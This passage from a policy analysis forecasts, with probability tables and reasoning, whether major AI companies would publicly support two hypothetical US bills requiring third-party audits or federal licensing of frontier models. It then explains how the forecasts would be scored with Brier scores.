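Forecasts are a fairer test. The ones below concern two hypothetical bills in the Congress that sits from January 2027 to January 2029. Both bills would apply to developers above SB 53's thresholds for training compute and revenue, and would replace matching state duties when the federal ones take effect.

The **audit bill** requires a government-licensed auditor to judge each developer's precautions every six months. The government can fine a developer that skips the audit but cannot stop it from releasing a model. The **licensing bill** requires a federal agency to approve each new model before release.

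Each percentage is the chance that the company asks Congress to pass the bill with its main requirement intact, if it takes a public side in its own name. Asking for smaller amendments still counts as support. If the company stays silent, the forecast doesn't count.

| Company | Supports audits | What would prove the audit forecast wrong | Supports licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | It asks Congress to remove the audits or make them voluntary | 7% |
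| Microsoft | 75% | It opposes compulsory assessment by outsiders | 30% |
| Anthropic | 70% | It opposes the bill because the government could not block a release | 30% |
| Google | 60% | It asks for self-certification in place of licensed auditors | 15% |
| Amazon | 60% | It opposes the licensed auditors in its own name | 10% |
| xAI | 40% | It endorses the bill | 15% |
| Mistral | 40% | It endorses the bill | 5% |
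| Meta | 30% | It endorses audits that also cover open-weight models | 3% |

All the licensing forecasts are below 50%, so each would be wrong if the company it covers asked Congress to pass the bill with the approval requirement intact.

The audit bill scores +1 for its alternative because stricter rules are a realistic alternative to it. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media wrote to Senate leaders asking for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Democrats, who have called for AI legislation, will also control both chambers. With this score, the procedure predicts support from the five companies at the top of the table and resistance from the other three.

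OpenAI has the highest figure because it has already backed a very similar requirement. When it supported the audits in the FRONTIER Act, it endorsed a federal mandate for third-party assessment for the first time, according to CBS News. Google's position is less certain. It accepts yearly audits of whether a company followed its own process, but the hypothetical bill would have auditors judge whether that process was good enough.

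Anthropic's figure is lower than OpenAI's because of preemption. Anthropic supports outside evaluation, but it has said that Congress should override state laws only with a rigorous federal standard, and it might not consider audits without blocking power rigorous enough. Google, Meta and OpenAI all supported federal preemption in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

If the audit bill did not preempt state laws, Anthropic's chance of supporting it would rise to 90%, while OpenAI's would fall to 65% and Google's to 45%. Congress could well drop preemption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which included preemption, within hours of its release.

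The licensing bill scores −1 because audits are an obvious milder substitute. The procedure predicts resistance from everyone except Anthropic, whose total is zero. The forecast departs from the procedure and gives Anthropic only a 30% chance of supporting the bill. Neither Anthropic's June framework nor its leaked draft would have required approval before release. Hashim judged that the draft came from a company that wanted to protect itself after an unpredictable administration had targeted it. Such a company is unlikely to ask for a licensing agency, even if its leaders believe that some models are too dangerous to release.

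Microsoft's estimated chance is 30%, the same as Anthropic's, because it accepted licences in 2023 and endorsed Hassabis's testing plan in 2026. It took both positions when no licensing bill was close to passing, so 30% may be too high. Hassabis proposed the plan as head of Google DeepMind, but Google's estimate is only 15% because the plan relies on an industry-funded body instead of a federal agency. OpenAI's estimate is much lower because Altman told the Senate in June that developers should not need government approval before a release.

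If Massachusetts legislators approve the evaluators before the session ends in January, Google would find a federal bill that replaced them more attractive, and the audit forecast for Google should rise to about 75%. The forecast for OpenAI is already so high that it would barely change.

Many of these forecasts may never be tested, because companies can avoid taking a public side on a bill that never comes to a vote. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

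The accuracy of the forecasts that get an answer is measured by the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, with support counted as 1 and opposition as 0. The 90% forecast that OpenAI will support the audit bill scores 0.01 if OpenAI supports it and 0.81 if OpenAI opposes it. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25 every time. If the average across these forecasts is not clearly below 0.25, the reasoning behind them was no more useful than guessing.
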